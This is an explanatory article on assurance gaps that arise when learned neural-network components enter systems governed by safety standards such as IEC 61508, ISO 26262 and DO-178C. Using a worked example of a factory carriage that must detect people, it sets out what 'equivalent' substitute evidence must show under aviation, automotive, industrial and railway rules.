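# Assurance gaps for AI components in safety standards, and equivalent evidence for safety properties

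## How safety standards build confidence in software

Safety standards for software set out how engineers must build and check programs whose failure could injure or kill people. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Civil aviation has a separate document, DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2011. All three build confidence in much the same way. Engineers start from the ways a system could hurt someone, turn these into requirements, then design, write and test the program, checking each step against the one before to form a chain of assurance.

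The chain of steps depends on people writing the program from requirements. Some systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. For such a component, engineers either cannot carry out certain steps or gain little confidence from them. Each of those steps is an assurance gap. Developers who meet a gap offer substitute evidence that the standard does not prescribe, and they must argue that it is equivalent, meaning that it supports the same safety claim with at least the same confidence. Judging that argument requires knowing which claims the ordinary steps support and how much confidence they provide.

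### Hazards, faults and integrity levels

Suppose a carriage moves pallets along a rail through a factory. A computer processes images from a camera above the rail and must stop the carriage when a person steps into its path. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident. In this example, the hazard is that the carriage keeps moving with a person ahead of it. A safety property is a statement about behaviour that must hold for the system to be acceptably safe. One for the carriage might be that whenever a person is within three metres ahead, the brake signal comes on within 200 milliseconds.

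Two kinds of fault can break that property. A relay in the brake circuit may wear out, which is a random fault. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but records of thousands of relays give a usable failure rate. The program may also contain a mistake, such as ignoring any shape smaller than a standing adult and so missing someone who crouches. This is a systematic fault, introduced in specification, design or training. Every copy of the program has it, and the failure recurs whenever the same circumstances arise.

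Standards require more rigour where a failure could cause more harm. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and cars have ASIL A to D. Aircraft software has five design assurance levels (DAL), with A the most severe. Suppose the carriage's stopping function needs SIL 2. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reproduces the failure rates that IEC 61508 sets for each level. For a function in constant demand, SIL 2 means a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. That target covers the whole function, from lens to brake.

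*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory Dstl, provides some of the vocabulary for checking software. Verification compares a product with its specification, while validation compares it with what the user needs. An assurance case organises the evidence from both into a logical argument that a system deserves trust, and a good one includes the results of serious attempts to make the system misbehave.

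### Why the standards prescribe methods

Engineers can check the relay against its share of the SIL 2 target because hardware wears out at rates that statistics describe well. They have no such rate for the program, because its failures come from mistakes and new software has little history to draw on. Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can demonstrate only about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far short of the target.

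IEC 61508 therefore treats the two kinds of fault separately. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) says the standard relies on a probabilistic analysis of failures and on an engineering life cycle meant to find and remove design errors. The standard deliberately omits a number for software. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that it gives a piece of software or hardware a "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of its fitness for use in a function at a given SIL, and adds that this choice is controversial. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* explains "SIL 2 software" as shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suited to a SIL 2 function. In aviation, DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, likewise stated explicitly that a software level implies no failure rate.

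There is little evidence that good methods produce safe programs. Habli and colleagues cite Redmill, who called the matching of methods to SILs a set of value judgements. They also cite McDermid, who found no support for the assumption that the processes for higher levels yield software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. Habli and colleagues describe a large inductive gap between following a process and producing a safe product. To address it, they propose an explicit argument about the product that shows how the test results and analyses bear on each safety function. The process still matters in this argument because a test report from a careful team deserves more trust than one from a careless team.

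To count as equivalent to the evidence a standard requires, alternative evidence for a learned component has to match a level of confidence that nobody has measured. The benchmark is a professional consensus about which methods suffice.

### The chain, link by link

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, reduce the standards to four principles and a fifth that governs how much effort to spend on the others, hence "4+1". The carriage can illustrate these principles with a conventional program. The program stores a picture of the empty rail, compares each new frame with it, and signals a stop when the changed area exceeds a set size.

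**Requirements must address the software's part in each hazard.** Without this first link, a team may check general correctness and never ask which errors injure people. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of infusion pumps with "key bounce", where the software read one keystroke as several and turned a rate of 10 millilitres an hour into 100. For the carriage, the analysts ask how the program could contribute to a collision and turn each answer into a requirement. The program could miss a person, react too late, or keep reading an old frame after the camera has frozen.

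Under ISO 26262, engineers assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to each hazard. The safety goal that addresses the hazard inherits that ASIL, as does every requirement below the goal (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018). In aviation, by contrast, a separate system safety assessment sets the software level before DO-178C applies.

**Engineers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them into detail.** "Stop within 200 milliseconds" might become 40 milliseconds for the camera, 100 for the comparison and 60 for the output circuit. "A person" might become "a changed patch larger than the threshold". The second translation is riskier because a worker in grey overalls on a grey floor may change too few pixels to exceed the threshold. The machine would then hit the worker even though the program met its detailed requirement.

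In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus overran the runway at Warsaw because of a fault of this type, and two people died. The high-level requirement to keep spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air was sound. The software worked exactly to its specification, which treated the aircraft as on the ground only if both main landing gears bore weight or, for the spoilers only, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, on one gear, and its wheel slid on the wet surface, so neither condition was met.

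Traceability is the standards' main safeguard. Engineers link each hazard to its requirements, and those requirements to design elements, code and tests, so that they can find any requirement without code or code without a requirement. The links show that each requirement has a corresponding design, code and tests, but not that these preserve the requirement's meaning. Hawkins and colleagues find the standards weak on this point.

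The standards are most detailed on how to show that software satisfies its requirements. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists in its contents a requirements specification, architecture, detailed design and code. Tests of single modules, of the integrated software, and of software and hardware together come next, followed by validation of the safety function. Under DO-178C, reviewers examine the high-level requirements, low-level requirements, architecture and source code in turn, according to the headings listed in FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Testers derive their cases from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. For the carriage, they would send a test dummy across the rail as a normal case and cut the camera cable as an abnormal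 one.

Engineers then check how thorough the tests are by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran during the requirements-based tests. Suppose one line issues a stop command if the patch is too large or the camera reports a fault. Statement coverage needs one test in which the stop command runs, and branch coverage also needs one in which it does not. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage, needs a case where the patch alone triggers the stop, one where the camera fault alone does, and one with neither. DO-178C requires this measure at its highest level. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or unnecessary code. However, full coverage does not mean the threshold is right, and a program can still fail to detect the man in grey overalls after tests have exercised every branch.

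Gaps in testing have led to serious failures. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early. Touchdown sensors can give brief false signals, and the tests had not adequately checked how the software handled them.

**Engineers must find and control hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.** Some of it arises from design decisions that look harmless. If the carriage's program refreshes its picture of the empty rail every few minutes to keep up with the daylight, a worker who stands still long enough to repair the rail becomes part of the background. The software on a Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 had correctly excluded a failed accelerometer years earlier, but a restart erased that status. When the backup failed too, the software used the broken unit again, and the crew had to disengage the autopilot and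 return. Other hazards come from plain errors. For example, an imprecise number conversion contributed to a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

Hawkins and colleagues judge this principle the least developed in the standards, which mostly leave hazard analysis to the system level and make the software team responsible for correctness. The revision of IEC 61508 goes some way towards addressing this. According to the catalogue entry from IEC (2026), the third edition moves software failure analysis from the final assessment to architecture design, when the design is still easy to change. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

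**Confidence must be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.** This is the "+1", which the standards apply through integrity levels. In IEC 61508, the level depends on how much risk reduction the function must provide. In aviation, it depends on the severity of a failure, and in ISO 26262 it also depends on whether the driver could still control the car. A system's design can reduce the evidence its software needs. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, the computerised protection system's software needed less evidence because an independent hard-wired system covered part of the risk.

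The level also determines who may check the work and how strictly. ISO 26262 has 83 software methods, and the required rigour depends on the ASIL. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, reproduces an informal scale of rigour for IEC 61508. R1 covers methods with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as tests that rely on the tester's judgement. R2 covers methods with objective criteria, such as a coverage figure, and R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof.

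| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, constant demand | Failures per demand, occasional demand | Least independence of the software assessor | Suggested rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Another person | R1 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Another person or department, depending on the project | R1 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Another department or organisation, depending on the project | R2 where available |
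| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Another organisation | Highest available |

Independent assessment guards against a team's blind spots, because the person who chose the pixel threshold is poorly placed to question it. The carriage is at SIL 2, so it needs at least an assessor who neither took part in the work nor is responsible for it. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the rigour column allows methods that rest largely on judgement, which is less strict than outsiders might expect.

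### How a neural network is trained and fixed

Problems like the one with grey overalls might lead a developer to replace the comparison program with a learned component. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a person looks like, but people can easily point to examples. In supervised training, the developer collects many pictures from the camera and has people label each one "person" or "no person".

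A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, that turns the pixels of a picture into an output. Here the output is a number *p* between 0 and 1, the network's score for "person". The result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, which start at random values. Training compares each output with the label by means of a loss function, a formula that gives a larger number for a worse answer. A common choice for a picture with a person in it is −ln *p*. A score of 0.9 then costs about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training program works out how the loss would change with each weight *w* and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

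*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and *η* the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developer can also make some mistakes cost more than others, so that a missed person weighs more than a needless stop.

Developers test the network on labelled pictures they did not use to train it. Dstl compares reusing the training pictures to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers. A network can fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Engineers call this overfitting, and only separate data can reveal it. Developers usually keep a third set of pictures for choosing settings, such as the score above which the carriage stops. They call this the validation set, though it has nothing to do with validation in the safety sense.

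The developer then freezes the network's weights, so the carriage receives a fixed calculation that gives the same output for the same picture. Results can still change slightly on the carriage's own computer, because small computers often store numbers less precisely than the machines used for training. Dstl therefore advises running most or all of the tests on the hardware that will be in use.

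A network that keeps learning in use adjusts its weights as new pictures arrive. Earlier test results therefore apply only to the version that was tested, and a change that improves detection in one part of the factory may worsen it in another. IEC 61508 has a procedure for software changes, and the third edition adds requirements for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to catch anything a change has broken. A fixed network fits this procedure because its developer can retrain it offline and submit the result as a new version, whereas a network that learns in use leaves no point at which an assessor could step in.

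## Where the standard checks fail for a component learned from data

Suppose the factory replaces the carriage's comparison program with a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The hazard, SIL 2 and the 200-millisecond limit remain the same. An assessor working down the chain of assurance would find nothing unusual until reaching the network's own requirement, "detect any person within three metres ahead".

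### Requirements that nobody can complete

The standards assume that engineers can write down what a component must do for every input. Reviewers compare each detailed version of a requirement with the version above it, so they can notice if "a person" has become "a changed patch larger than the threshold". A network learned from data has no detailed version to compare. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) call this problem the semantic gap, meaning that the normal conditions for completely specifying the intended function do not hold.

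The missing detail is hard to write, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* illustrates with pedestrians. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a person, but that rule misses someone in a wheelchair. Anything over eight feet tall is very probably not a person, but neither are many shorter things. Engineers can use both rules as a partial specification, though most of the difficult cases lie between them. More formal notation does not help much, because a rule about legs still needs a definition of a leg in terms of pixels.

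Developers therefore write a general requirement and collect labelled pictures. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that the training data then serve as the specification. They are a poor replacement because they cover only the pictures collected, whereas a written rule covers every picture that fits it, including those nobody has taken. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American consensus study, makes the same point and adds that safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that a picture lying between two training pictures should get an answer between theirs. Adelard doubts that trained models are this smooth, and warns of odd results between points that testers have checked.

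For the carriage, the gap might be a worker kneeling behind a pallet in a pose that no one photographed. A reviewer cannot point to the line of the requirement that omits her, and training does not catch the omission either. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) observe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training cannot also serve as verification, because it fits the network to the same examples that a verifier would use to judge it.

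### Weights that trace to nothing

Traceability links let engineers find code that has no requirement behind it. They are therefore a defence against behaviour nobody asked for.

The National Academies committee describes an image classifier that was meant to distinguish bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If a programmer had written "if there is snow, answer bear", that line of code would have traced to no requirement, and a reviewer would probably have asked about it. In the classifier, there was no such line to review because training had spread the snow rule across weights that also served legitimate functions. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) explains that engineers cannot follow the effect of any single weight because a network often has millions of them and different groups are active for different inputs. Salay and colleagues point out that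 two training runs on the same data can produce very different weights with similar behaviour. Even if someone could map weights to functions, the map would be out of date after the next run.

Engineers also use the links for repairs. When a conventional program fails, they correct the faulty code and look up which requirements and tests it affects. To correct a network, they have to use new data or change the model, and Adelard considers the effects impossible to predict except in the simplest models. The change can alter the network's behaviour on every input, including those it handled correctly before, so the team has to repeat all its tests and usually the training as well.

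Code review fails for a related reason. In a walk-through, colleagues follow a program's reasoning step by step and often notice mistakes that no test would have triggered, but a colleague who opens the carriage's network finds only columns of numbers. This is a particular loss for perception, where a reader can manage without a full specification, so review could have made up for some of what the requirements lack. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, anyone could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector, since everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like.

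### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is meant to expose blind spots. NASA's software handbook demands 100% for safety-critical code on the grounds that every unexercised line or decision is an unknown risk. A network small enough to work by hand shows why the figure means so little for a learned component. The network compares the brightness *n* of one spot in the new frame with the brightness *e* of the same spot on the empty rail, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

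*a* = max(0, *n* − *e*)

*b* = max(0, *e* − *n*)

score = *a* + 0.6*b*

The first line responds to things brighter than the floor, and the second responds to darker things. A conventional program outside the network stops the carriage if the score exceeds 0.2. The weight of 0.6 should be 1, but the training pictures included few people in dark clothes.

The floor has a brightness of 0.5. A tester sends in a colleague in white overalls, with *n* = 0.9. This gives *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0 and a score of 0.4, and the carriage stops. The test has run all three lines, and because the code contains no "if", there are no other branches to take or conditions to vary. This one test therefore achieves 100% coverage by every measure in DO-178C.

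A programmer may instead write max(0, *x*) as a conditional that returns *x* if *x* is above zero and zero otherwise. Each of the first two lines now has two branches, and the test with white overalls covers one branch in each. A second test, with a colleague in black (*n* = 0.1), covers the other two. The score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the carriage stops again. Both tests have passed and coverage is complete, even by the strictest measure, because each decision contains only one condition. (If both lines share a function that contains the conditional, the first test alone gives complete coverage.) But when a worker in dark grey (*n* = 0.25) walks onto the rail, the score is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the carriage drives on.

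Coverage measures which code has run, so it misses a fault in the value of a weight. If the developer had set the weights at random instead of training them, the test with the white overalls would still have given 100% coverage for the version without branches. In a hand-written program, someone wrote each branch for a reason, so a branch that the tests never reach is a useful clue. A network's code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the network has learned. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work in the aircraft industry, also write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give full coverage of a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, writes that coverage therefore cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

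Testing every combination of active and inactive units would be far more demanding, since a hundred units could have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Researchers have proposed measures in between, such as neuron coverage, which is the share of units that the tests activate. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that coverage criteria can be too weak to be useful or too strong to compute.

A failed test also means something different for a learned component. ISO 26262 treats any failed software test as serious at every ASIL, because programmers can correct every error they know about. It allows some hardware failures, because some random ones are unavoidable. A neural network typically gets some of its test pictures wrong, and further training may fix those errors but introduce others. Its developer therefore has to ask for a tolerance that the standard allows only for hardware.

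### Single faults and the computer on board

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers suppose that one element fails, trace the effects through the system and ask whether they could hurt someone. For the old program, they might suppose that the stored picture of the rail is out of date. The analysis gives them a list of causes, with a test or safeguard for each.

Opinions differ on whether the method still works. Salay and colleagues saw little difficulty in 2017. They argued that whatever went wrong in training, the result is an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails, so the existing guidance applies. Adelard finds it infeasible to trace a deficiency in the input through a complex model to its output, and considers even the notion of a fault inside such a component contestable. The two positions concern different levels of the system. Engineers can still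 ask what happens if the network misses a person, and design the brakes and barriers accordingly. But they cannot list the reasons why it might miss one, so they can no longer use the analysis to identify the dark grey overalls as a cause. Adelard concludes that engineers do better to treat the failures as random, even though they are systematic, because nobody can say which inputs cause them.

A network can also behave differently on the carriage than it did on the training computer. The standards call for tests in conditions as close as possible to real use, to expose differences in compilers or processors. Developers train networks with tools and languages that may be unsuitable for safety-critical machines, then convert the result for a small processor. Suppose the conversion stores weights in steps of 1/64. The weight of 0.6 becomes 38/64, or 0.594. A worker who is darker than the floor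 by 0.335 then scores 0.201 on the training computer, which is enough for a stop, but 0.199 on the carriage, which is too low.

Engineers can catch many such changes by running both versions on the same pictures, and under some conditions they can prove that the versions match, so this check has become harder but has not failed outright. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), from a project of the European aviation regulator with the company Daedalean, makes it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the transition. However, comparing the versions does not account for differences between the surroundings in which the training data was collected and those in which the network operates. A camera mounted at a slightly different angle from the one that took the training pictures can do as much harm as a rounded weight, and a network may have fitted to incidental features of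 the place where its developers collected the data.

### Checks that still work

The program that reads the weights and does the arithmetic is ordinary software. People write it from requirements, which can be complete because the program only has to multiply numbers, add them and pass on the result. Reviewers can read the code, and coverage measurements are as useful as they are for other conventional software, since a line that no test reaches indicates a missing test or a useless line. Static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, can prove that the program will not crash from dividing by zero or reading outside its memory.

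Interface tests and tests of resource use also apply directly, and may be easier for many networks than for conventional programs. A simple fixed network performs the same number of operations for every picture, so engineers can bound its running time and memory without searching for the slowest path through the code. They can test whether the comparison stays within the carriage's allowance of 100 milliseconds, as before.

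Tools for preparing data and training the network are harder to check. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, showed that static analysis could build confidence in supporting software. They noted that much of this software is in Python, which had no formally based analysis tools at the time, and recommended that organisations consider rewriting deployed safety-critical parts in a language they can verify.

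Cofer describes a gap in the middle of a process that is otherwise mostly unchanged. Engineers can control how they collect the data, set up the training and implement the finished model. The weight of 0.6 came from the step between setting up the training and implementing the model. The inference program would pass every check, because the carriage runs the model correctly and on time, even though the resulting score is wrong.

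### Counting the losses

Several groups have checked how much of the standards still applies to learned components. Salay and colleagues found that machine learning affected five areas in two of the ten parts of ISO 26262. They then sorted 34 of the software part's 75 techniques, those for single units, by whether they applied unchanged, needed adapting or made sense only for code. About 40% of the 34 made sense only for code. The techniques that the standard highly recommends were more often applicable, but mainly at the lower ASILs, where there is less risk.

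That figure is a rough guide, because it counts a rule against using one variable name for two purposes as much as a walk-through. The authors also assumed that learning is confined to individual units connected by programmed software. A network that steers a car directly from camera images has no such units, and they advised against allowing it.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki rated individual checks and scored two situations separately, giving a method double weight where the standard highly recommends it. By this weighting, about half of the methods remain for both verification and testing when a component is readable but has no specification. When it has a specification but isn't readable, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods. A person detector has both problems. The study doesn't score that combination,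 but the result cannot be better than the worse figure in each category, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain.

| Check on a software unit in ISO 26262 | Use for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Interface test, resource usage test | Apply directly |
| Requirements-based test | Applies as far as a partial specification reaches |
| Fault injection test | Applies with new methods, such as random changes to weights |
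| Walk-through, inspection | Need a model that people can read |
| Formal verification | Needs a proof that the trained model satisfies the partial specification |
| Control flow and data flow analysis | Specific to code, though some models have a similar structure |
| Statement, branch and condition coverage | Need substitute measures |
| Comparison of design model and code | Does not apply |

The last rating seems too strict. Running a trained network and its converted version on the same pictures is much the same test.

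In aviation, the committees that write the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems compared them with a typical machine-learning process. Their 61-page "statement of concerns", *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International with EUROCAE, 2021), also sets out what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concludes that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. They find the same concerns in an earlier industry study, *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020). Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 research papers from 2015 to 2020 and reported that no certification method yet existed for safety-critical software that uses machine learning.

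Standards bodies have since published guidance specific to machine learning, but the older documents still cause difficulty. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, explicitly mentions deep networks. It judges that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, covers them most fully, but that the standards together still do not address all their limitations. *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) proposes adding life-cycle phases for machine learning to ISO 26262.

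British nuclear assessors expect a justification with two legs, and Adelard finds that both are weaker for machine learning. The first leg is excellence in production, which depends on accepted good practice. Machine learning practice is still experimental, and following it would not remove faults phase by phase as conventional development does. The second leg is independent confirmation, which for the trained model is often limited to black-box testing.

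In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes uncertainty in assurance arguments and look for extensions to conventional methods that would bring autonomous AI systems to a comparable level of integrity. They claim only that the extensions, in combination, may help reduce the gaps. The National Academies committee finds that today's learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, and blames statistical assumptions that give rare events too little weight. Training normally reduces the average error, so a network can achieve a low average by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The committee adds that some assumptions, such as that the training data vary in all the ways that future surprises will, cannot be checked before the system is in use.

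### An open environment or a learned component?

Some safety engineers would attribute much of the gap to the task. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as operating in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, with objectives that people can only partly define. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, but the developers of an autonomous car have to transfer those decisions to a machine. This account doesn't depend on training, and the carriage's old program supports it, because a man in grey overalls could defeat that program even though it was written by hand and met its detailed requirement.

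A learned component with a complete specification tests this view. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network that engineers compare with lookup tables, which give the correct output for every point on a grid of inputs. They run the network on the whole grid and store every deviation. Because they test every point, they don't need statistical arguments about unseen inputs on the grid. This is manageable when the network has few inputs. Five inputs with 40 possible values each make about 100 million combinations, which a computer that evaluates a million a second can finish in under two minutes.

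The weights of such a network are as unreadable as those of any other, and structural coverage is just as uninformative, but neither problem matters much here. If the tables are correct and the system never needs an answer between grid points, engineers have already seen every network output the system will use. This favours the view that the standard checks fail because the environment is open.

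Whether engineers can verify a learned component depends on the number of possible inputs as well as on the specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Engineers can use such an algorithm to find the right answer for any input, so the semantic gap largely disappears. If there are too many inputs to test them all, however, they still have to rely on a sample, and behaviour between the sampled points depends on weights they cannot interpret. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. The 26% that Salay and Czarnecki calculated for verification applies when the specification is complete but engineers cannot interpret the component. Learning therefore adds a separate gap, which closes only when engineers can check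 every input or prove something about all of them at once. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision functions may be intrinsically unverifiable for the properties that matter to a vehicle's safety, but they expect that engineers can state suitable properties for other functions, such as planning.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes that a team may use machine learning only when a programmed component cannot acceptably meet the safety requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" would justify a network, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" would not, because radar or laser sensors with conventional code can meet that requirement. The factory could adopt the obstacle requirement if it can accept a carriage that stops for stray cardboard. Unfortunately, unless the conventional algorithm is unacceptably slow or large, the rule excludes the networks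 that engineers can check most thoroughly and reserves learning for functions whose requirements nobody can fully specify.

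## What substitute evidence must show, and the rules that allow it

A factory that keeps the network on its carriage must find a substitute for the checks it has lost. Most safety standards and several laws allow this, often using the word "equivalent" or a similar phrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

An equivalent method meets the objective of a step in a standard in a different way. IEC 61508 highly recommends full statement coverage at SIL 2, because engineers need to know whether their tests have exercised the whole program. The factory might instead measure the network's neuron coverage and argue that this serves the same objective.

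Equivalent confidence requires the substitute evidence to justify at least as much belief in a safety property as the standard evidence would for a conventional program. Here, the property is that the carriage brakes in time for a person ahead. A network might miss fewer people than the old program even if its developer has weaker evidence to show it.

Equivalent risk requires that the whole system, including its fences, speed limits and working habits, hurt people in the factory no more often than an accepted system would.

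A developer can achieve one of these without the others. The tests with white and black overalls activated both units of the three-line network, so neuron coverage was complete. The carriage still drove towards a worker in dark grey. The factory has arguably found an equivalent method but has gained very little confidence in the safety property.

A better detector can come with a higher risk, because the risk also depends on how many people step in front of the carriage. Suppose we knew the true rates. Each year 1,000 people step in front of the carriage, and the old program misses four in a million, or one person every 250 years. A new network misses eight in a million, but the factory also fences most of the rail, so only 100 people a year step onto it. The carriage then misses one person every 1,250 years, so the risk is lower even though the detector is worse. Now suppose instead that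 the network misses only two in a million, and the managers take down a barrier because the carriage seems so reliable. If 4,000 people a year then cross the rail, the carriage misses one every 125 years, which is twice the risk with the old program.

Equivalent risk can also count in favour of a learned component. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. He adds that he might one day have to explain why he did not use it, if it would have prevented an accident.

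### Aviation

To use an alternative method under Section 12.3 of DO-178C, an applicant must show that the method satisfies the objectives of DO-178C or one of its supplements, explain why the system still meets its safety objectives, and get the certification authority to agree. The section mentions an assurance case as one way to present the explanation.

The applicant may use a different method but must still meet the objective. This is difficult for a learned component because several objectives concern things it does not have. For example, one objective is that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, but a trained network has no low-level requirements in the usual sense. An applicant can hardly satisfy such an objective by another method without first agreeing with the authority on what the objective should mean for a network.

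One alternative in section 12.3 suits some networks. If software is simple and isolated enough for engineers to bound its inputs, they may be able to test every input in place of another verification activity. This would work for the small network that engineers compare with lookup tables at every grid point, but not for a network that reads camera images. The section gives no guidance on software reliability models, which predict failure rates from development data, because the committee judged that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results for this purpose.

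The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C in an advisory circular as one acceptable means of complying with the airworthiness regulations, not as a regulation itself, so an applicant may propose a different means. For large aircraft, these regulations include the rule that a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable.

The FAA makes an "equivalent level of safety" finding when a design does not meet an airworthiness rule. Under 14 CFR 21.21, it may still issue a type certificate if the provisions not complied with are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". For instance, if a rule required a contact switch on the carriage's front bumper, a lower top speed might compensate for leaving it out. An applicant who drops DO-178C but meets every airworthiness rule by other means does not need this finding. Where the rules are inadequate because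 a design feature is novel, the FAA writes special conditions under 14 CFR 21.16 to establish a level of safety equivalent to that in the regulations.

Equivalence therefore depends on the safety of the aircraft under American aviation law, but on software objectives under DO-178C. An applicant with a weak case under DO-178C may have a stronger one at the aircraft level, for example because a conventional system limits what the network can do.

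### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262 allows a developer to depart from a requirement if a written "rationale is available that the non-compliance is acceptable" and someone assesses that rationale under the standard's own rules. The tables of methods are even more flexible. A developer may replace a listed method with an unlisted one, but must explain why the replacement complies with the requirement that the table supports.

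For structural coverage, that requirement is to evaluate whether the tests are complete. A developer who offers neuron coverage instead must therefore explain why it reveals incomplete testing, and the worker in dark grey is a good reason to doubt that it does. The developer could also offer no substitute, because one test can fully cover a network's code. The component would then comply with the table on paper, even though the coverage result provides no information about the network's weights. An assessor who only looks for departures from the standard would miss this gap.

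IEC 61508 grades its techniques by SIL. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one marked "positively not recommended", should explain the choice during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The 2010 edition also lists properties that the techniques are meant to secure, such as correctness with respect to the specification and predictable behaviour, so the explanation can refer to these properties instead of only comparing method names.

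The entry in those tables that has caused confusion, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults during operation. It doesn't cover the carriage's network, which detects people. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 (the carriage's level) or above, because AI may get in the way of properties such as understandability and testable design. Even for fault correction, "not recommended" means that the developer needs a good explanation for using AI, not that AI is banned. The same paper counts DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high levels, but DO-178C contains no such ban.

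KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by two researchers at the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, concludes that IEC 61508 has no usable information on AI. When no standard applies, British law allows a developer to argue for safety from first principles, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Under that guidance, the developer should take a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

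### European railways and the AI Act

EU railway law is the clearest example of equivalent risk. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company that makes a significant change to a railway must use one or more of three methods to show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable.

- It can apply a code of practice that the railway sector widely recognises, or justify a less familiar one to an independent assessment body.
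- It can compare the system with a reference system that use has already proved acceptably safe, and that has similar functions, interfaces and conditions. If the two differ, the new one must reach "at least the same safety level".
- It can estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with a criterion.

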